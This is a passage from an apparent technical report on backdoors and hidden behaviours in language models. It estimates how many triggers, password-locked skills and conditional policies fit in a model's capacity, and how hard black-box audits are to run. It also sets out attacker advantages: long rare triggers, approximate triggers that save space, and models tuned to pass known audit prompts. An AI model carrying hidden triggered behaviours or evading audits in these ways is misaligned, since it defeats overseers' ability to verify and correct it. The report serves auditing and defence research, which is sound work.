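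In some of the datasets that Basareh and colleagues used, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, so a network that had learned this rule needed to store only half of the facts. From 360 facts upward, these datasets fit in narrower networks than random datasets did. This advantage disappeared with the limited tuning, so a network doesn't always learn a rule that would save space.

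When training data far exceeds a model's capacity, the model is more likely to retain a hidden conditional policy, which is a general rule, than a long list of unrelated passwords and responses.

A model can learn rules before it is full, though. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of the possible problems in modular division, a form of arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The larger models usually memorized the training answers first and learned the general method later, a delay known as grokking. Some smaller models learned to solve unseen problems without this delay, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorize every training answer.

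Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. In their experiments, the time needed to memorize random data depended mainly on what fraction of the model's capacity the data would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when it fills 10% of the capacity, and about 3,100 when it fills 50%. The same data fills a smaller fraction of a larger model's capacity, so larger models memorize it sooner and can store arbitrary exceptions before they find a general rule.

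## Turning bits into numbers of backdoors, skills and policies

The example model can store an estimated 8 × 10⁹ to 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits. To turn that into a number of hidden behaviours, an auditor has to work out how many bits one behaviour takes up:

1. Decide how many of the model's bits are available for hidden behaviours.
2. Price the trigger. The price depends on how many other inputs the model must tell it apart from, and how often it may get this wrong.
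3. Price the response. The price depends on how much of the response the model could already produce.
4. Add the two prices and divide the available bits by the total.

Behaviours that need computing machinery of their own require one more check, because interference between them can set a lower limit than storage does.

### Pricing the trigger

The counting limit assumes exact triggers, meaning that the model responds to K chosen strings and no others. Specifying these strings takes about log₂(M/K) + 1.44 bits per trigger, where M is the number of possible strings. For five-token triggers in the example model, this is about 51 bits when K is 400 million. Choosing one of a million responses for each trigger adds 20 bits, for a total of 71 bits per backdoor, so 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits can hold about 400 million backdoors.

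Real networks don't always store triggers exactly. Gaperon-8B, for example, learned to switch to French in response to three particular Latin words in almost any order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others at least 96%, and the complete reversal 70%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French.

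Suppose a model may also respond by mistake to a small fraction r of the strings that are not triggers. Computer scientists call this problem approximate membership, and r is the false-alarm rate. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) cites a proof by Carter and colleagues that recognising K triggers takes at least about K log₂(1/r) bits when M is much larger than K.

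The bound follows from another counting argument. With any given setting of its stored bits, the model accepts at most about rM strings as triggers, so that setting can cover at most about C(rM, K) groups of K triggers. There are C(M, K) possible groups, so the model needs at least about C(M, K) / C(rM, K) settings to cover them all. This ratio is about (1/r)ᴷ, so storing the setting takes at least about K log₂(1/r) bits. For example, naming one string out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If the model may accept 100 strings as long as the right one is among them, ten settings are enough, and choosing among them takes about 3.3 bits.

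The number of bits needed per trigger doesn't depend on M, the number of possible triggers. *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), a set of lecture notes, similarly shows that the size of a Bloom filter, a common data structure for approximate membership, doesn't depend on the number of possible items. A false-alarm rate of one in a billion takes about 30 bits per trigger, whether the trigger is five tokens long or 500. Specifying a 500-token string exactly would take about 7,800 bits.

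Bloom filters use 1.44 times the minimum space, and Dietzfelbinger and Pagh describe a structure that comes much closer to the minimum. It is an array of short bit strings that doesn't store the triggers themselves. A fixed scrambling rule assigns each input a few positions in the array, and the structure combines the strings at those positions into one answer. The builder chooses the strings so that every trigger produces the right response and a 30-bit signature calculated from the trigger. Any other input produces an arbitrary answer, whose signature has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the one calculated from that input. With six positions per input, the array needs only 0.4% more entries than there are triggers.

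At a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, a backdoor in the example model takes 30 bits for the trigger and 20 for the response. The table shows how many such backdoors would fit.

| Bits available | Exact triggers | One false alarm in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 × 10¹⁰ (highest working estimate) | 400 million | 580 million |
| 8 × 10⁹ (lowest working estimate) | 110 million | 160 million |
| 2.9 × 10⁸ (1% of the highest estimate) | 3.7 million | 5.8 million |

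The bottom row is the most realistic for a model that also has to be useful, but the 1% share is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how much a working model could spare. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, note that a model's memory for one family of arbitrary facts can be far smaller than its parameter count suggests. Even so, 3.7 million is about 150 times the 24,576 secret pairs in the largest fingerprinting experiment described earlier.

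### What false alarms cost the attacker

Approximate triggers save space but make a backdoor easier to discover. With a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, about 3 × 10¹⁴ five-token strings would set off some behaviour by accident, or roughly 540,000 for every planted trigger. A 1,000-token prompt contains 996 five-token strings, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, about one such prompt in a million would set off a behaviour by accident. Raising the rate to one in a million would increase the ceiling from 580 million backdoors to 720 million, but about one prompt in a thousand would then cause a false alarm, and ordinary users would soon notice.

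An attacker may be able to do better than this, because the bound limits only the average over all five-token strings, and most of those are gibberish that nobody types. If the false alarms came mainly from gibberish, ordinary prompts would rarely cause them.

Guo and Li generalise the bound to models that give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. They prove that the minimum memory per stored item is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the scores for stored items and the scores for everything else. If the model always accepts triggers and accepts other strings with probability r, the divergence is log₂(1/r), as before. If it also misses a fraction m of the triggers, the price per trigger becomes

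(1 − m) log₂((1 − m)/r) + m log₂(m/(1 − r)).

If a tenth of the triggers fail and the false-alarm rate is one in a billion, each trigger takes 26.4 bits, compared with 29.9 when every trigger works. Counting only the triggers that work, the figure is 29.4 bits each, so tolerating failures barely reduces the bits needed per working trigger. Gardner's method led to a similar result for a single threshold unit.

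The theorem also predicts which mistakes a model with too little memory will make. Under the usual training objective, such a model does best by being confident about every stored item and equally confident about some false ones. Guo and Li found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings, and in larger language models fine-tuned on invented identity numbers and real book numbers. They studied facts and did not test backdoors. If backdoors follow the same pattern, a model crowded with them would also respond to many strings that nobody planted, and an auditor would be more likely to find one of those strings by chance.

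### Pricing the response

The 20 bits allowed for a response so far only select something the model can already produce, and new text takes more. A reply of 100 random tokens takes about 1,560 bits, which with a 30-bit trigger would lower the maximum number of backdoors from 580 million to 18 million. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits because the model can predict much of it. If the model needed an average of 3 bits per token to get the wording right, 100 tokens would take 300 bits, and 87 million backdoors would fit.

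At the other extreme, the response may be something the model often does in other circumstances, such as writing French. Two 2026 studies of the Gaperon models examined how a trigger activates such an ability.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They looked for the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) that matter most to the switch. Using activation patching, they ran the model on a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without any trigger, replacing a head's output for English text with its output for text in the other language. This gave two lists of the ten most important heads, one for the trigger and one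 for natural language.

The lists had between three and six heads in common, depending on the model and the language. Chance alone would almost never produce an overlap of five. Disabling the shared heads harmed the models' German, both with and without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, so the evidence that these heads are necessary is weaker for French. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to the large amount of French in the training data.

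*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into one signal at the last position of the prompt, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then travels through the middle layers separately from the model's ordinary representation of French. Simple classifiers trained to recognise French from the model's internal activity therefore classify it as English almost until the end. The last layer's feed-forward part turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

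These findings are consistent with each other if the backdoor has its own recogniser and its own route through the middle of the network, and starts using the ordinary components for French only in the late layers. Three of the most clearly shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30. The studies differ somewhat on how much the components just before the last layer contribute.

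The backdoor therefore needs bits for the recogniser and the route, but none for French itself. If the model has 1,000 abilities that a trigger could call on, choosing one takes 10 bits, and the whole backdoor takes about 40. Even if all the triggers led to the same response, so that the choice took no bits, the 30 bits for each trigger would keep the maximum number of backdoors below a billion.

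This saving applies only to abilities the model already has. The second team estimated that German made up less than 1% of the training data, and their measurements of the German trigger were too inconsistent to use. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in this way or need their own.

### How small a switch can be

Experiments on latent skills give a separate estimate of how many bits a switch needs. Morris and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics with 13 numbers, which occupy 208 bits. They multiplied each number by a fixed random matrix and used the result to adjust the strongest existing directions in the model's weight matrices. All the adjusted matrices shared the same 13 numbers. On a set of school-level word problems, 13 numbers raised the score from 76% to 91%, and 120 raised it to 95%. A single number raised it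 by about four percentage points.

Those results used reinforcement learning. When the same model learned from written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to the skill, and that the model needs space for all of them because nothing marks them as irrelevant. A reward contains very little information, but nearly all of it is relevant. They also found that larger models need smaller updates to reach a given share of their best performance, which suggests that switches become smaller as models grow.

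The number of parameters people usually train is a poor guide to how many a new behaviour needs. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters. A more compact design has 196, and the method Morris and colleagues introduced can go down to one. An auditor who assumed that a new behaviour needs as many parameters as an ordinary adapter has could overestimate the requirement by a factor of 100,000 or more.

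Other research supports a low estimate of the bits needed per behaviour, without relying on specially chosen directions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a model's ordinary performance and its performance after full training. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of what a model can do, if the model already has the ability. Teaching a new ability is different. According to Donoway and colleagues, a model that already knows the components of a task absorbs less and less from additional examples, while one that has to learn them from scratch gets increasing returns.

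Password-locked models show the same thing, and their makers know exactly which skill is hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), when a task required a long answer, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less of the performance, however many the researchers used.

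Hiding a skill behind a password therefore takes roughly 50 to 240 bits. Both figures include 30 bits for the password. Selecting the skill adds 20 bits in the lower figure and 208, the number from the mathematics experiment, in the upper one. With 1% of its measured capacity, the example model would have room for 1.2 million to 5.8 million such switches. But each switch needs a learned skill behind it, so the number of latent skills can't exceed the number of skills the model has learned, which nobody can reliably count. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have repeatedly found latent abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

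### Policies that reuse machinery and policies that need their own

Many conditional policies also take few bits to specify. For example, when the model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers about other maritime subjects, it must have drawn on tendencies and knowledge it already had. Choosing one of 10,000 topics takes 13 bits and choosing one of a million existing ways to respond takes 20, for a total of 33. As the earlier table of topics showed, the number of such policies depends on the auditor's list of conditions, not on the size of the model.

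Other policies would require the model to contain a new computation as well as the trigger for it. An example is a policy of secretly carrying out a novel multi-step calculation whenever some condition holds. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration that separate computations can share the same weights. It describes a way to store many models in a single set of parameters and retrieve them individually. Each model could be trained for thousands of steps with little effect on the others.

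The theory of superposition is about how far this sharing can go. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A space with D dimensions has only D exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with D. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can represent far more features than it has neurons.

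Computing with features takes much more of a network's capacity than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n conditions of the form "A and B" at once. The backdoor triggered by an American codebase together with a particular company name depends on a condition of this kind. The proof is a version of the counting limit. There are so many possible lists of conditions that the weights need many bits to specify one, and a layer of n neurons has only about n² weights. For 4,096 neurons, the formula gives about 1.4 million conditions, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

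Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) obtained a lower figure with a different construction. Their deep network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, or about 262,000 for 4,096 neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) relates the gap to the values passed between stages of the calculation. Hänni and colleagues pass on approximate values and correct the errors later, while Adler and Shavit restore clean yes/no values after every stage. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the differences between published bounds also depend on how the inputs are encoded and how few are active.

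### Many small circuits in one network

A condition of the form "A and B" is much simpler than a policy. A better model of a policy is a small network of its own, or circuit, with d neurons in each layer. The question is then how many circuits can share a large network with D neurons per layer if at most z of them are active at once. Researchers working on this problem have arrived at a limit of about

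K ≈ D² / (z²d²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding formula for merely storing d-dimensional features is e^(D/8zd)/d. With D = 4,096, d = 8 and z = 4, the formulas give 16,384 circuits and about 1.1 million stored features. Doubling D to 8,192 raises the number of circuits fourfold, to 65,536, and the number of stored features to about 10 trillion.

Noise limits the number of circuits. In the construction behind the formula, several neurons of the large network carry copies of each circuit neuron's value, which the network averages to recover the original. Circuits have to share neurons, but the layout ensures that any two circuit neurons from different circuits share at most one large-network neuron. When a circuit is active, its signal leaks through the shared neurons into inactive circuits. This leak is typically a fraction √(zd/D) of the signal, or about 9% in the example.

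The leak causes errors in the next layer. An inactive circuit has no activity of its own, but its weights still process the leaked signal and return some of it to the active circuits. All K circuits can contribute. Their contributions are unrelated and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of K and reaches about √(zKd²/D²). For this to stay well below the active circuits' own signal, K must be well below D²/(zd²). Keeping the error small for every circuit, even with the worst combination of active neighbours, lowers the limit on K by roughly another factor of z, which gives the formula above.

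The original 2024 version of this argument was right about the noise within a layer but wrong about how noise accumulates over several layers. If nothing suppresses the noise, each layer multiplies it by about √(Kd/D), which is 5.7 for 16,384 circuits in the example, so it would overwhelm the signal almost immediately. The corrected 2025 version connects each circuit to only a small share of the neurons, all of which are rectified linear units. As long as the noise is small, neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay at zero and pass no noise on. The corrected version reaches the same main conclusion as the original, that the number of circuits grows in proportion to the number of weights.

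The figure of 16,384 is still too high. With that many circuits, the formula predicts that noise will be half as strong as the signal in the second layer. Because noise in active circuits keeps accumulating, it would equal the signal by the fifth layer. A usable network would need far fewer circuits, but the formula doesn't determine how many because it leaves out the constant.

### Testing the formula by hand

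To test the construction at realistic sizes, the researchers set the weights of a network by hand, with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of width 4. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional arrow by its own fixed angle in every layer, but only if a separate on/off signal was on.

The average circuit did better than a trivial guess for four of the five rotations when one circuit was active, and for three when more were active. But all 557 circuits worked for only two rotations when one was active and for only one when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed at zero, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others, and the errors grew much faster than the theory predicts. The researchers thought active error correction might keep the circuits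 working for more layers, but doubted it would let the network hold many more circuits.

For one active circuit, the formula gives 62,500 circuits at this size, so 557 is about 0.9% of the theoretical figure. At the same percentage, the example model would hold about 150 circuits with four active, instead of 16,384, and about 2,300 with one active. Its 4,096 neurons could hold 512 circuits if they were divided into separate groups of eight, with no sharing and no noise. With four circuits active, this kind of superposition would therefore be worse in a model of this size than giving each policy its own neurons. It becomes worthwhile only in wider networks or when fewer circuits are active.

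A different construction avoids noise completely when exactly one circuit is active. It divides each layer into blocks of d neurons and assigns every circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The active circuit's activity alternates between its two blocks from one layer to the next until the calculation is finished, while a strong negative input silences all the other blocks. There are (D/d)² ordered pairs, and each has its own small grid of weights connecting its two blocks, so no two circuits share a weight. Its designer tested a version with 1,024 main neurons and 256 extra ones for control signals, which held 16,384 circuits of width 8. This happens to match the figure calculated above for a much wider network with four active circuits. The test covered a single layer, but each layer's output has the same format as its input, so layers can follow one another.

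At the example model's width, this design could hold 262,144 circuits, using 521 extra neurons per layer and two extra layers. However, the input has to specify which pair of blocks to use. In a real model, earlier layers would need extra capacity to determine which policy applies. The design also doesn't work if two policies are active together.

The example model has room to store many more policies than any of these figures. A circuit of width 8 running through 32 layers has 2,048 weights, which take up about 7,400 bits at 3.6 bits each. The model's full measured capacity could hold 3.9 million of these circuits, and 1% of it could hold 39,000. With four circuits active at once, noise therefore limits the number of policies more than storage does. The theoretical ceiling could be higher, though, because the formula treats each layer as a single grid of D² weights. If the example model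 had 32 layers, each would contain about 15 times that many. If all of them were equally useful, the ceiling would rise from 16,384 to about 240,000.

It is unclear whether trained language models come near these limits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that small trained networks do compute in superposition, but how they do it depends on their design and training objective. It also warns that being able to read a feature from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. Early attempts to break GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into independent mechanisms have rarely found more of them than a layer has neurons. The researchers suspect that what look like many separate abilities may come from far fewer general circuits.

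### Ceilings for the three kinds

The table shows the results for the example model, assuming a width of 4,096. Conditional policies have two rows because the number of bits each one needs depends heavily on whether it can reuse mechanisms already in the model.

| Kind of hidden behaviour | Cost of one | Ceiling | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a freely chosen trigger and response | About 50 bits, or 71 to 78 with an exact trigger | 580 million using all measured capacity, 5.8 million using 1% | How much capacity a working model can spare |
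| Latent skill behind a password | 50 to 240 bits | 1.2 to 5.8 million switches using 1% of capacity, and never more than the number of skills learned | How many separate skills the model has |
| Conditional policy that reuses existing behaviour | About 33 bits | The number of conditions on the auditor's list | Which conditions to list |
| Conditional policy with its own circuit of width 8 | About 2,000 weights, plus room to limit noise | 512 with separate neurons, 16,384 in theory with four active, 262,144 with one active | The constant in the noise formula, and whether training produces such circuits |

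## What exhaustive testing by queries would take

The example model could hold millions of backdoors in 1% of its measured capacity. The number of prompts needed to find them, or to show that there are none, depends on what the auditor wants to establish. The counts below assume black-box access, meaning the auditor can send prompts and read replies but can't see the weights.

### Four goals and their costs

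The easiest goal is to estimate one average rate, such as the share of replies that contain an error, from random prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives it in this form: the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, misses the true average by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). To keep the probability of missing by more than 0.01 to at most 5%, an auditor needs n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 prompts. The model's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model doesn't require more prompts, just as a larger country doesn't require a larger poll. But a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a thousand has a rate only a tenth the size of this margin of error.

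To look for rare behaviours, the auditor can instead put an upper limit on the trigger rate ε. The probability that n random prompts all come back clean is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when ε is about ln 20 / n, or 3/n. So 18,400 clean prompts support a limit of about 1.6 in 10,000, and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million clean prompts. This assumes that the auditor recognises misbehaviour every time. If the auditor catches only half of it, the limit doubles to 6/n.

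Even a low limit on the failure rate can leave many failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. One failure per million messages would be more than 2,500 failures a day.

The 3/n limit covers all hidden behaviours together, so the auditor doesn't need to know how many there are. Finding all of them takes far more prompts than finding one. If a model had 1,000 hidden behaviours that each appeared on a different millionth of prompts, 3,000 prompts would probably reveal at least one. The auditor would need about 9.9 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing them all.

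A more ambitious goal is to identify which function the model computes. If each question has A possible answers, q questions can produce at most A^q different sequences of answers, even if the auditor chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. Telling 2ᴮ functions apart therefore takes at least B / log₂ A questions. A 20-token answer carries at most 312 bits, so the example model's 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits require at least 410 million questions. The figure would be lower if many settings of the weights computed the same function.

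The hardest goal is to rule out every five-token trigger. The auditor would have to try all 3.1 × 10²³ strings. At a billion strings a second, which is 35,000 times ChatGPT's reported traffic, this would take about ten million years. Each extra token in the trigger multiplies the time by 50,000.

| What the audit would establish | Prompts needed | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One average rate, to within 0.01 | 18,400 | Accuracy and confidence |
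| A trigger rate below one in a million | 3 million | The limit and confidence |
| Which function the model computes | At least 410 million | Bits in the weights and in each answer |
| No exact five-token trigger | 3.1 × 10²³ | Vocabulary and trigger length |

The third figure is a minimum for ideal questions that each yield the full 312 bits. It may look too low, because an auditor who had identified the function would also know all its triggers, but questions about exact triggers yield almost no information. If exactly one string is a trigger, a normal reply to another string rules out only the string tested and provides about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ bits. To distinguish a clean model from every model with a single backdoor, an auditor has to test every string, as with the threshold unit that deviates on only one pattern.

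### Why adaptive questioning doesn't help

Choosing each query based on earlier answers can save many queries when those answers narrow down what remains. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with a threshold unit that has d inputs. The auditor varies one input at a time, repeatedly halving the interval in which the output changes from no to yes. When the inputs are normally distributed, roughly d queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate how often the unit outputs yes.

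An auditor can't find an exact trigger by repeatedly halving the search space. Srivastava proves this with a trigger set chosen by a random scrambling rule. The rule assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m inputs are independent, so each of m queries hits a trigger with probability ε whatever the earlier answers were, and the chance that m queries find one is at most mε. For a single five-token trigger placed at random, a year of testing at a billion prompts a second would have about one chance in ten million of finding it.

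Srivastava also considers triggers that are rarer in testing than in use. For example, developers might test a self-driving car with little snow and then sell it to someone in a snowy region. Suppose that a harmful model's triggers make up one in 10,000 test prompts but one in five prompts in use, and that the auditor sends 1,000 random test prompts. The auditor doesn't know whether the model is this one or a harmless one that behaves identically on all other prompts. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the rate of harm in use will be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two. The 3/n rule therefore applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled, and an attacker who knows the triggers can make the distribution in use very different.

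### Models that may change after the audit

The first two counts also assume that the model stays the same. Yan and Zhang consider a company that switches to another model after the audit. The auditor can't detect the switch if the new model gives the same answers to the audit's questions. They assume that the auditor knows what class of models the company uses, and call the models in that class that match all the recorded answers the version space. An audit is manipulation-proof to a tolerance t if, for every model in the version space, the quantity being audited is within t of the auditor's estimate.

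They study demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which a model outputs yes for two groups of people. In one example, a model always outputs no for the first group but can give any pattern of answers for the n people in the second. A small, fixed number of random queries usually estimates the difference to within 0.25. A manipulation-proof estimate takes a number of queries proportional to n, because if the auditor has queried the model on only half of the second group, the company can still switch to a model that outputs yes for everyone in the other half without changing its earlier answers.

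Plain estimation takes on the order of 1/t² random queries. For manipulation-proof audits, Yan and Zhang calculate the number of queries needed by treating the audit as a game. The auditor picks each question to minimise the total number of queries, and an opponent picks each answer to maximise it. The game ends once the models consistent with the answers so far differ by at most 2t. No deterministic audit can guarantee success with fewer queries than this game takes. That number is at most of order ln|H| / t², where |H| is the number of models in the class, but even approximating it is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. Yan and Zhang also give a practical randomised algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of the optimum but has to fit new models to the answers repeatedly.

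About 8.8 trillion random prompts, or nearly ten years of ChatGPT's reported traffic, would be enough to distinguish the example model, with 95% probability, from every model that differs from it on more than 1% of prompts. Any one such model matches all n answers with probability below 0.99ⁿ. There are at most 2ᴮ of these models, where B is the number of bits in the weights, so the chance that any of them matches is below 2ᴮ × 0.99ⁿ. The number of prompts needed to bring this down to 5% is proportional to B. A model's capacity therefore makes rates of hidden behaviour harder to bound when somebody can choose the model after seeing the audit's prompts, but not when the model is fixed beforehand.

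### When no strategy beats random sampling

The gain from choosing questions carefully depends on how flexible the models are. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that there is no gain if the class can produce every possible labelling of the inputs. The range of demographic parity across the version space is then

2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested).

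The proof compares two extreme models in the version space, where all models agree on the tested inputs. One labels every untested member of group 1 yes and every untested member of group 2 no, and the other does the reverse. Both exist because the class contains every labelling. The gap between them is the untested share of group 1 plus the untested share of group 2, regardless of which inputs the auditor tested or what the answers were. An auditor who tests 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2, and choosing those inputs at random works exactly as well as any other strategy that tests the same proportions. The same holds if the auditor doesn't know the class, because then every labelling is possible.

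Few models can fit every labelling, so Godinot and colleagues also analyse a simple model with limited memory. This "dictionary" stores answers for m inputs and says no to everything else. If the groups have N₁ and N₂ members, of whom u₁ and u₂ remain untested, the range is

min(u₁, m′)/N₁ + min(u₂, m′)/N₂,

where m′ is m minus the number of yes answers the auditor has found. Their simulation uses 1,000 inputs, 300 of them in one group. The table applies the formula to an auditor who tests the same share of both groups and gets only no answers.

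| Inputs the dictionary can store | Range after 100 tests | Range after 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 1.61 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 1.40 |

The range is the same as in the theorem when the memory is large. A small memory narrows it from the start, but clean answers don't narrow it further, because all 50 possible yes answers could still be among the untested inputs. A language model with exact backdoors resembles the small-memory case. Even 1.9 billion five-token triggers would make up only about 6 in 10¹⁵ of the possible strings, and no feasible number of clean replies would lower that upper limit.

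Godinot and colleagues then tested about 500 configurations of four common kinds of model on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes. They measured capacity by how well a configuration could fit random labels, and manipulability by the average range left after a random audit of 10% of the data. Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets and came close to the maximum of 2 on two of them. Choosing the most manipulable configuration instead of the most accurate one usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the configurations that performed best on new data mostly had low capacity and were easy to audit, so the difficulty comes mainly from companies that choose a model to evade the audit.

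The theorem doesn't apply directly to the example model on all five-token strings, because the model's weights can fit at most 128 billion arbitrary yes/no labels. But practical audits use far fewer prompts than that. Godinot and colleagues extend their result to models that can fit any answers on an audit set of limited size and remain accurate elsewhere, as large networks often can. A developer who knew the prompts in advance could probably train a language model to pass such an audit without changing its behaviour on other prompts.

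Later papers propose ways to make manipulation harder. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor starts with a set of models that would be reasonable for the task and uses it to recognise suspicious answers. This works only if the company doesn't know what the auditor expects. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) relaxes that requirement by using cryptography to hide the questions from the company.

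Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give a method that still works when the owner falsifies some answers during the audit, as long as each comparison between groups is corrupted with a probability below one half. They also answer a question that Yan and Zhang left open, about how many queries a fairness audit needs. Up to a constant factor, it needs at least the smaller of 1/(2t) and the number of comparisons a model could change one at a time without affecting the others. Exact backdoors have a similar structure. Any one of 3.1 × 10²³ strings could be the only trigger, so an auditor must either test them all or tolerate a small trigger rate.

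### What shrinks the search

Finding one exact string that has no effect on anything else would take ten million years. But real models generalise, so they tend to treat similar prompts in similar ways, which can make the search much shorter.

Many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers. If a trigger still works with any one of its five tokens changed, perfectly spaced test strings would cut the search to about 40 years at a billion prompts a second. If a single token is enough, as Microsoft found in some models, 50,000 prompts would cover the whole vocabulary.

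The auditor can also test many strings at once if the trigger works anywhere in a text. Using 1,000-token prompts that never repeat a five-token string would cut the testing time from ten million years to about 10,000, but the surrounding nonsense text might interfere with the trigger.

Triggers may also be natural phrases. Testing the ten billion most common five-token phrases would take ten seconds at a billion queries a second, or four days at ChatGPT's reported traffic. This would help find behaviours that ordinary users could set off. An attacker who wants to keep a backdoor secret has no reason to choose a common phrase, and can easily use a longer one. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B is nine tokens long, and there are about 2 × 10⁴² possible strings of that length.

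Some hidden behaviours can be set off by inputs that nobody intended as triggers. If a model filled with approximate triggers has a false-alarm rate of one in a billion per token, about 3 million random prompts of 1,000 tokens would probably set off at least one behaviour. The auditor would learn that something was wrong without learning any of the planted triggers.

Broad conditional policies are the easiest to find. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers to one maritime question 4.3% of the time, so about 70 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. Asking such a question 70 times on each of 10,000 topics would take 700,000 prompts. Covering every pair of topics would take 3.5 billion prompts, about one day of ChatGPT's reported traffic. These estimates assume that the auditor's list includes the right topic and that the question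 for that topic brings out the behaviour.

### Estimating rare outputs from samples

Nearly all the replies collected by random sampling are ordinary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose the problem of estimating the probability of outputs too rare to measure this way. They tested two methods on small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce a rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Both did better than random sampling, and the search did best. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

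*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same test on models with one, two and four layers, to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top-ranked output. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searches over inputs often found no example of the rarest outputs and so estimated their rate as zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

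Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if the chance of passing each of eight successive thresholds is one in ten, the chance of passing all eight is one in 100 million. The method's estimates were less biased but varied more from one token to another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the model's internal activity, and some estimates were far too low where the real activity didn't fit that distribution. An auditor shouldn't treat an estimate of zero from any of these searches as evidence that no trigger exists.

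Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random replies to it are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single reply can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model about the size of the example model, always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

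Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating so many replies. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful reply is 100 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as one hundredth of a reply. The method matches the results of random sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and can estimate rates of harmful replies of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

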